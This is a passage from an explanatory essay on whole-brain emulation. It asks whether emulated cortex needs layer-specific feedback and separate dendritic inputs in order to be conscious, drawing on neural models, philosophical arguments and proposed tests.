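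Changing the strength of synapses altered the model's firing rates but had little effect on the pattern of currents, while moving synapses to other parts of the dendrites altered the pattern of currents but had little effect on firing rates. A single cell with two ends illustrates why. If current enters at the tuft, it leaves lower down, which gives a sink above and a source below. The same input near the cell body gives the opposite pattern. A weak input near the cell body and a stronger one at the tuft can therefore produce the same number of spikes with nearly opposite currents.

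At least in this model, we can therefore infer little from firing rates about where a synapse lies. This result may depend on the model's dendrites being passive. With active dendrites, a strong input to the tuft could start a calcium spike and a burst, so moving the synapse might change the firing rates a good deal.

The model matched the recorded firing rates without any feedback from the higher area. It matched the rates and the currents together only after Rimehaug and colleagues added this feedback to the dendrites of cells in layers 2/3 and 5. Feedback was most important in the later part of the response.

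This result is a problem for judging an emulation by its spikes. On Lamme's theory, a V1 without feedback from higher areas lacks a central ingredient of conscious vision, yet the simulated V1 produced about the right firing rates in each layer without it. A plain flash is an easy test, though, because it contains no figure to separate from a background. In monkeys, removing the higher areas has its clearest effect when there is such a figure. The rates were also averages over groups of neurons, and a model can match an average without matching individual cells.

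The position of inhibitory synapses may matter too. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* describes a detailed model of the rat's somatosensory cortex. The modelers rewired the network so that each type of inhibitory neuron contacted the parts of other cells that it preferentially targets in electron microscopy data. After comparing the rewired network with the original, they predicted that this targeting shapes cortical activity. An emulation that placed feedback correctly but scattered its inhibitory synapses at random could therefore respond incorrectly.

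### Models of heard and missed sounds

*Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, by Fernandez Pujol and colleagues, uses a model to compare heard tones with missed ones, whereas the flash experiment did not compare seeing with failing to see. The model represents a patch of auditory cortex, with pyramidal and inhibitory cells in layers 2/3 and 5. It can receive input near the cell bodies, which represents feedforward signals, or on the apical dendrites, which represents feedback from other areas or input from part of the thalamus.

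They first fitted the response to missed tones, using one input near the cell bodies at 47 milliseconds and one on the apical dendrites at 84. For heard tones, they kept these two and added a second, longer apical input at 169 milliseconds. They then tried three other explanations. The table gives the error of each, where a lower number means a closer match to the magnetic signals recorded from people.

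| Inputs in the model | Error, missed tone | Error, heard tone |
|---|---|---|
| Cell body, then apical; a second apical input when heard | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Cell body only; one apical input when heard | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Cell body only; one apical and a second cell-body input when heard | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Stronger inhibition near layer 5 cell bodies | 1.41 | 0.80 |

The preferred explanation fits best, but only by a small margin for heard tones. It also has one more adjustable input than the explanation in the second row, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

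The inhibitory version is the most instructive because someone who saw only the magnetic signal might confuse it with the version that has a second apical input. Exciting the apical dendrites and inhibiting the cell bodies both drive current down the dendrites, so both can produce a signal of the right shape outside the head. But with the second apical input, the model's layer 5 cells fired in bursts when the tone was heard, while with stronger inhibition they did not fire at all.

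Fernandez Pujol and colleagues rejected the inhibitory version partly because it fitted missed tones badly and partly because they had no physiological reason to make the inhibition so strong. They also cited mouse experiments suggesting that layer 5 cells must fire for an animal to detect a stimulus. This last argument is reasonable, but supporters of the apical theories cite the same experiments, so it gives those theories no independent support.

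In the preferred version, missed tones also produce an apical input, but heard tones produce a later and longer one that has most of its effect in layer 5. If the model is right, the presence of apical input is not enough for hearing a tone, and its timing or duration also matters. An emulation that sent feedback to the right dendrites but cut it off too early might reproduce the response to a missed tone.

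In *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, Whyte and colleagues also included the thalamus in their model, linking it in a loop with bursting layer 5 cells. The model reproduced the main findings on touch detection in mice, including the effect of an experimental intervention. They then used it, with the same parameters, to simulate visual rivalry. The same mechanism determined whether the model detected a touch and which image was dominant.

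One mechanism could explain both tasks without new tuning, which is impressive. But models don't need apical dendrites to reproduce switching between images. In simpler models, two groups of point neurons inhibit each other, and the active group's firing gradually weakens until the other group takes over. To support the apical theories, the bursting model would have to make a prediction that these models don't, such as a particular change in layer 5 firing just before perception switches. Whyte and colleagues do derive new predictions for physiologists to test.

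Neurons with two input sites can also be useful in networks that don't model the cortex. Muckli and colleagues describe artificial neurons in which context controls how strongly they pass on a signal. They stay mostly silent when the signal is irrelevant and fire bursts when it is relevant. On a simple logical problem, these neurons learned faster than two-compartment neurons that didn't use context this way, and a network inspired by them processed sound and video more efficiently. The benefits came from how the neurons combined their inputs, so they do not depend on cortical layers.

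### The mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. According to the Allen Institute in Seattle, which helped build the model, it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The University of Electro-Communications, the Japanese partner, says the model has columns with six layers and neurons with realistic shapes.

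This model seems like it could satisfy the full-layer reading, and it is far larger than the detailed model of V1. But its neurons are simplified in an important way. Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the makers of the simulation software, states that the run used the "Perisomatic model". Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that neurons of this type have their main ion channels around the cell body. Their dendrites have the right branches but lack the channels near the top of the apical trunk that start a calcium spike.

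The way modellers fit these neurons makes the problem worse. The Allen Institute's *Biophysical Models* describes adjusting each model cell until it reproduces the firing of a real neuron in a slice when an electrode injects current into the cell body. A model cell can pass this test perfectly and still respond wrongly to input on its tuft, because the test doesn't include such input.

The connections are also less exact than one might expect from the number of synapses. The team drew on the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which maps labelled axons but not the dendrites they contact. In the published version of the software, the modeller sets rules for which populations connect and where, and the program places synapses at random within those rules. Two feedback synapses that are close enough in a mouse to start a dendritic spike together might end up on different branches of the model cell.

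The simulation shows the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that it lacks detailed sensory input, the ability to change its connections and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as acetylcholine that alter how neurons respond. Without sensory input, researchers cannot use it to test whether feedback changes the response to a stimulus. The missing neuromodulators matter especially for the apical theories, because the link between the apical dendrite and the cell body depends partly on acetylcholine. The model also leaves out the thalamus, which helps maintain that link.

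The project aimed to show that computers can run such a model, and none of this counts against that aim. Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds for each simulated second, and Arkhipov estimates that a macaque brain with six billion neurons would fit on the same machine. He also stresses that building a model does not make it "complete or accurate", and the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* calls the simulation a proof of concept. Computing power is growing faster than the data. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator on the scale of 100 trillion synapses, but modelers still have to decide what a synapse on the tuft does in a simulation of any of these sizes.

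### Why matching activity does not establish experience

The point-neuron models suggest that layers influence activity mainly by determining which cells connect, and a modeller can list those connections without arranging the cells in space. Dendrites can also make a signal's effect depend on where it arrives and what else the cell is doing. A modeller can include this in a two-compartment neuron, or even a point neuron with two kinds of input, if somebody has measured the effect well enough. The idea that depth itself makes no difference follows from how the models work, but none of the comparisons tested it separately by moving a working apical compartment to another layer while keeping its inputs and ion channels the same.

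If someone did, and the flat network fired exactly like the layered one, the two might still work differently, so it would be unclear whether they had the same experiences. Plesser and colleagues discuss how very different settings of a large model can produce similar behaviour, and Alexandre René found this when fitting a simplified model to a reduced version of the Potjans and Diesmann network. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters. They recommend measuring how a brain responds when researchers activate or silence particular neurons. In the example at the start, that would mean changing *F* and *B* independently, which would soon distinguish the two rules.

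Better tests can show that a model works the same way a brain does, but they still measure activity, which can carry information that people do not consciously see. When part of a scene is covered, for example, V1 carries information about what lies behind the cover, but people do not consciously see it. Muckli and colleagues suggest that people are conscious of the object in front, and that some of the V1 activity signals the absence of something expected. A model that reproduced this activity perfectly would have copied a process that, in people, does not make the hidden scene visible.

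The model of auditory cortex reproduces a signal that accompanies hearing a tone, but few people would conclude that a small simulated patch of cortex hears anything. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory can say it doesn't, because the patch has no higher area to exchange signals with. A supporter of apical amplification would need a different explanation, because the simulated layer 5 cells receive apical input and fire in bursts. Supporters of the two theories can therefore disagree about the same simulation even when they agree about what each of its neurons does.

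## Which emulation designs meet each requirement

Most programs represent a simulated neuron as a set of entries in memory: its type, coordinates, present voltage and a list of synapses, each with a target, a strength and a delay. At every time step, the program uses some of these entries to calculate the next voltage. If it doesn't use the coordinates, a programmer can change those of a layer 5 neuron to place it at the surface of the simulated cortex, and every cell will fire exactly as before.

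A cell's coordinates can still matter while a program is building the network. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model rat cortex, had no complete wiring diagram to copy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its modellers placed cells in simulated tissue, connected them where their branches came close enough, and then removed many connections to match measured densities. Moving a cell before the cells were connected would give it different partners, but moving it afterwards would not.

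### What layers carry in tissue

In real tissue, a cell's layer is linked to its connections, the sites where its inputs arrive, its delays and the electric fields around it. A program can keep or drop any of these independently.

An emulation can store the connections between cell types as a list of synapses or a table of probabilities. It preserves where an input lands on a dendrite only if the model neuron has more than one input site, or if the program labels the synapses and treats the groups differently. It can store each connection's delay as one number, but an error of a few milliseconds could make a synapse weaken when it should strengthen, or the reverse. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which the order of two spikes, to within 5 milliseconds, determined whether a synapse grew stronger or weaker.

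A neuron's position can itself affect a running program only through electric fields. Current flowing through one neuron slightly changes the voltage outside its neighbours, which may make them easier or harder to excite. The fields of parallel apical dendrites could add up in a way that a flat sheet of neurons would not reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it only "possible" that an emulation needs such effects, since the space between cells and the insulation around axons confine them to a few places. Including them would require a program to divide the space between cells into about 1.4 trillion pieces, each 10 micrometres across, and store roughly 10 terabytes of data.

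### Levels of detail in 2008 and 2025

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sorts models into eleven levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. A level 4 model tracks which neurons connect and when each one fires. It can include layer-specific connections but usually has no dendrites. Level 5 adds the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell, so a synapse on the tuft can differ from one near the cell body. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each part, which could help model how acetylcholine keeps the dendrite and cell body linked.

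The consensus in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. That range includes both models that fail the separate-input reading and models that can meet it. Two participants thought that level 8 or 9, which track complexes of proteins, might be necessary at first. The poll was about a working emulation, not a conscious one, but Sandberg and Bostrom already suspected that point neurons could not capture everything dendrites compute.

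How much detail a modeller can drop depends on scale separation, meaning whether large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the small-scale parts. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without tracking each atom, but they cannot predict turbulence in a fluid without modelling its smallest movements. A two-compartment neuron is enough if one or two variables can sum up a tuft's effect on the cell, but not if single branches affect the output in ways those variables miss. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, complains in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation*, that the roadmap concentrates on scanning structure. It does not address system identification, the problem of working out what rules an unknown system follows. He thinks nobody can settle the level of detail without solving that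 problem.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web version) sets a more explicit minimum than earlier definitions. It requires a minimal emulation to include nearly all the brain's neurons, a range of cell types, an accurate wiring diagram and activity at the timescale of spikes. It also requires "at least point neurons", so a model could meet this standard and still fail the separate-input reading.

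According to the full report, two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations to capture how the dendrite and cell body interact. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron modelled with one to five compartments needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second but only 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Memory and the links between processors are now the main bottlenecks, so this low memory requirement makes a separate input site for each neuron look feasible.

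The first whole-brain emulations will probably be of fruit flies or larval zebrafish, which have no neocortex, so their designers won't have to decide whether to reproduce layer-specific cortical feedback. That decision becomes pressing only with the mouse. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for emulating a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

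### Five designs

All the designs in the table include V1 and higher areas that influence each other.

| Design | Any-feedback reading | Separate-input reading | Full-layer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent point neurons without layers | Met | Not met if all inputs simply add up | Not met, because there are no layers |
| Point neurons with layer-specific connections | Met | Not met if all inputs simply add up | Partly met: right cells, but no tufts in layer 1 |
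| Two-compartment neurons without layers | Met | Met if feedback reaches a compartment of its own and modulates the response | Not met, because there are no layers |
| Compartment neurons with laminar targeting | Met | Met only if the dendrites respond as real ones do | Met |
| Synapse-by-synapse copy | Met | Met only if the dendrites respond as real ones do | Met if the copy keeps each synapse's place on the dendrite |

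Point neurons could meet the separate-input reading if a programmer gave them a second kind of input, like the modulated neuron described earlier.

In an emulation that uses two-compartment neurons in a flat sheet, it is hard to decide which feedback should go to which compartment. Sending all of it to the apical compartment would be simple, but real feedback also reaches other parts of the cell. Using a single rule for every cell would satisfy the separate-input reading in principle, but could lose much of what feedback does in the animal.

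Emulations that use multi-compartment neurons and target synapses to specific layers can still lack dendritic calcium spikes. The detailed mouse models built so far place synapses at realistic depths, but their dendrites cannot produce these spikes.

A synapse-by-synapse copy keeps the original brain's laminar targeting if the scan records where each synapse sits on each dendrite, so designers don't have to decide whether feedback should end in layer 1. They face that decision mainly when they simplify the copy, which they have a strong incentive to do because it reduces the number of compartments to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that emulating a human brain with 10¹¹ neurons and about 10,000 compartments per neuron would take 10¹⁵ compartments. With two compartments per neuron, the total falls 5,000-fold, to 2 × 10¹¹.

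Suppose a team simplifies a detailed copy of the cortex in stages. It first groups the synapses on each neuron's apical tuft into one compartment and the neuron's other synapses into a second. This loses the individual branches but keeps the two sets of inputs separate. Merging the two compartments removes that separation but keeps every connection between cells. Replacing those connections with average connection probabilities for each cell type loses the individual partners but keeps the layers as categories. The layers disappear only when the team also merges the cell types. A model can therefore still have layers after it has lost the separate tuft input that the cellular theories require.

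Even an unsimplified copy depends on information that the scan may lack. Electron microscopy reveals the shapes of neurons but little about their ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom also note that some synapses are "silent" because they lack a type of receptor, yet look the same as working ones in micrographs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe some progress, since the size of a synapse in the mouse somatosensory cortex predicts its strength. But a modeller cannot work out from the strength of a tuft's synapses whether the tuft can produce a calcium spike.

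### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that experience depends only on a system's functional organisation, so two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences whatever they are made of. He calls this organisational invariance. If he is right, a builder can leave out anything that isn't part of the organisation.

To support this, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour cannot change, because the remaining neurons receive the same signals. If experience faded, the person would go on describing bright colours while seeing dim ones or none. Chalmers finds it highly unlikely that someone's thoughts could fail to match their experience in this way. In a related thought experiment, a switch alternates between a circuit of neurons and an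 equivalent circuit of chips. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience would "dance" back and forth without the person noticing.

The argument's implications for layers depend on what a chip has to reproduce. Consider a layer 5 cell that fires once when only its cell body receives input and three times when its tuft receives input as well. A chip that just added its inputs would respond wrongly to some combinations, so its neighbours would receive different signals and the argument would not apply. A chip with two input sites could respond correctly to every combination, whether or not one of those sites lay in layer 1. If single neurons are the right units to replace, the argument therefore justifies omitting the tuft input's depth in the cortex but not its separation from the cell body's input.

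But it does not establish that neurons are the right units. Surgeons might replace the whole visual cortex with a device that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain but has no feedback inside it. The unfolding argument relies on such devices being possible in principle. The person would again behave as before and insist that nothing had changed. If that is enough to show that experience survives, none of the three readings can be right. Otherwise, Chalmers needs another reason to choose neurons as the units. As *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out, functional organisation is a matter of abstraction, so someone has to choose how fine-grained it is. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's capacities for behaviour, and both replacements could meet that condition.

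*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) makes a different objection, that Chalmers assumes much of what he needs to prove. Only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so when he stipulates that the two systems are functionally indistinguishable, he rules out any evidence that a feeling has changed.

Copying a function without its structure may also be harder than the thought experiments suggest. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) cites Rosa Cao's argument that complex, integrated functions constrain fine structure more than functions that can be split into simple, independent parts. A chip that replaced a layer 5 cell would have to respond to acetylcholine and to the cell's recent history as well as to spikes. The more of these responses it has to reproduce, the more it may come to resemble the cell.

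Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's intrinsic causal structure. It holds that a system is conscious at only one grain, and that a digital simulation of a brain is not conscious at all. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the rival view that a simulation with the relevant organisation at its own coarse grain would support experience at that grain, whether or not a finer grain also does. On this view, a flat emulation might be conscious, though not necessarily with the experiences of the original brain.

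Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, takes a still more permissive view, conjecturing that conscious states depend on patterns of neural activity but not on how those patterns are caused. If so, a network trained only to predict brain recordings and behaviour might be conscious without reproducing any particular circuit. He points out that surgeons can produce visual images, emotions and even an urge to act by electrically stimulating the brain. But feedback and dendrites still work in the stimulated brain, so these cases do not show that the pattern would be enough without them.

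### Whether software lacks the necessary circuitry

In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) argue that language models are not conscious, partly because they have nothing equivalent to two-compartment pyramidal neurons, the thalamus or the brain's arousal systems. They write that consciousness in mammals depends on "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons", the most common kind of point neuron. They use dendritic integration theory, which Aru and Larkum helped to develop, to explain why consciousness disappears in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

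A brain emulation can include all of these missing features, and none of them is a cortical layer. A flat sheet of two-compartment neurons connected to a simulated thalamus and arousal system would have them all. Aru and colleagues accept that other architectures might support consciousness, so the absence of mammalian features is evidence against consciousness rather than proof that it is absent.

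Their deeper worry, however, is that consciousness might depend on processes inside neurons, while software usually models only the signals between them. They compare consciousness to cellular respiration, which releases energy only when real molecules react, so a program that describes respiration cannot power a cell. They do not claim that consciousness is like this, only that researchers have to take the possibility seriously. If it is, all five designs fail, including the most detailed copy, so this worry gives a builder no particular reason to keep the layers.

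*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* answers objections of this kind by asking what causal role the biological material plays. If respiration matters only because it supplies neurons with energy, a computer's power supply might serve as well. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests another reply. Single neurons are more complicated than simple models allow, but this may constrain which algorithms could produce digital consciousness rather than count against its possibility. The evidence about dendrites would then help a builder choose what to program.

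### Checks a builder could run

A team with an emulation that has active dendrites and can report what it sees could show it faint or masked figures, count how often it reports them and measure the late figure-ground signal in V1. The team could then change the feedback and repeat the test with the same images and random noise, which no experimenter can do with an animal. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue that brain simulations should predict several kinds of measurement, not only spikes. The team should also compare current sinks, because moving synapses along the dendrites barely changed firing rates in the mouse V1 model.

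The most direct check is to move feedback synapses from the tuft to the cell body. In the earlier example of a signal weakening along the dendrite, only about a sixteenth of the voltage reached the cell body, so the same input arriving there directly would have about sixteen times the effect. The team should run one version with the moved synapses at their original strength and another with them weakened to a sixteenth, so that weak feedback arriving alone has the same effect as before. If the second version still behaves differently from the emulation with feedback at the tuft, the difference would point to how the tuft combines its inputs with each other and with activity at the cell body.

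Another check is to shuffle the layers in which feedback ends while keeping its total strength constant. Suppose an axon makes 60 synapses in layer 1, 10 in layers 2 and 3, and 30 in layers 5 and 6. Moving the 60 from layer 1 to cells in layer 4 keeps the total at 100, but the axon now contacts different cells, so the team could not tell whether any effect came from the change in depth or the change in cells. The team should also keep the proportion of inhibitory targets the same, because changing it could alter the network's balance of excitation and inhibition.

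To test the effect of depth alone, the team would change only the coordinates and leave each synapse on the same compartment of the same cell. This cannot alter the firing in a program with fixed delays and no electric fields, so any change in firing would mean that the program uses the coordinates somewhere the team has overlooked.

Replaying recorded feedback is a further check that bears on Lamme's theory. The team records every feedback spike that reaches V1 while the emulation looks at an image, then repeats the run with the recording in place of the live feedback. With the same image and noise, V1 fires exactly as before, although the exchange is no longer two-way. On Lamme's theory, the emulation should then lose something essential to conscious vision, yet no measurement in V1 could detect the loss. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) raises the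 same difficulty for the whole brain, using a thought experiment about recording neurons' spikes and artificially evoking them.

### What the results would mean

If the emulation stops reporting figures after the feedback moves to the cell body, the separate input matters for that ability in that model. The team would still have to rule out a more general disturbance, since a large rewiring could disrupt attention, memory or speech. They could compare the result with the effect of moving an equal number of other synapses. They should also let the altered emulation learn for a while before retesting it, so that it has a chance to adapt, as reeler mice do while growing up.

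If the reports change only when shuffling connects the axons to different cells, that is evidence for cell-specific wiring but not for depth. If they change when the feedback is moved along the dendrites of the same cells, that supports the separate-input reading, provided that the change impaired perception and not just reporting. Neither result would support the full-layer reading over a flat design that kept the same partner cells and compartments.

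Unchanged reports would show that the model does not need the original placement for the abilities tested, but they would be much weaker evidence about experience. An emulation of a person says it sees red because the copied circuits produce those words, and its speech circuits will produce them whenever they receive the same signals. Its reports are better evidence than those of a language model, which learns from text full of human descriptions of experience. But they are not independent of the processes the team is trying to test.

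Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel's substitution argument applies if a theory implies that moving the feedback changes the emulation's experience, but the emulation's reports stay the same. Anyone who trusts the reports must then conclude that the theory is wrong. A supporter of apical amplification could instead reject the reports, but would then find it harder to rely on reports in the experiments that support the theory. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that a broad class of functionalist theories avoid this argument because the required substitutions do not exist for them. The team should therefore decide before running the test whether it will accept the emulation's reports as evidence.

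### The cost of being wrong

Since none of these checks can prove that an emulation is conscious, a builder also has to consider the harm a mistake could do. Sandberg and Bostrom expect demand for virtual animals in drug testing, partly to avoid harming real ones, and note that concern for animal welfare might extend to emulated animals. If the emulations can suffer and nobody recognises it, a laboratory could repeat a painful experiment on thousands of copies. Protecting emulations that cannot suffer, on the other hand, may slow medical research and lead to more living animals dying in experiments.

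One simple way to compare these mistakes is to let *p* be the probability that a design is conscious, *D* the harm of wrongly denying it moral status and *G* the cost of wrongly granting it. Protection is the better choice when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, or *p* > *G* / (*D* + *G*).

If wrongly denying moral status is nine times as bad as wrongly granting it, protecting an emulation is worthwhile when the probability that it has moral status is above 10 per cent. A builder who thinks the any-feedback reading has a reasonable chance of being right could not then dismiss a network of point neurons merely because it lacks apical tufts.

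Aru and colleagues predict that language models will not suffer in any sense that should matter to society. They argue that shutting down such a program has no real consequence for it, whereas an organism has to keep itself going or die. This argument works less well for emulations. A laboratory could save an emulated mouse and restart it later, but if the mouse feels pain, that pain matters while it lasts. Aru and colleagues also rely on language models having no experiences, and it is uncertain whether the same is true of an emulation.

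The balance changes for a person who wants to replace their own brain with an emulation. If a flat emulation has no experiences, treating it as that person would hide their death. They therefore have good reason to insist on the most detailed emulation available, even if the full-layer reading is probably false. A flat emulation could deserve protection from painful experiments and still be too risky to offer anyone as a way to survive.
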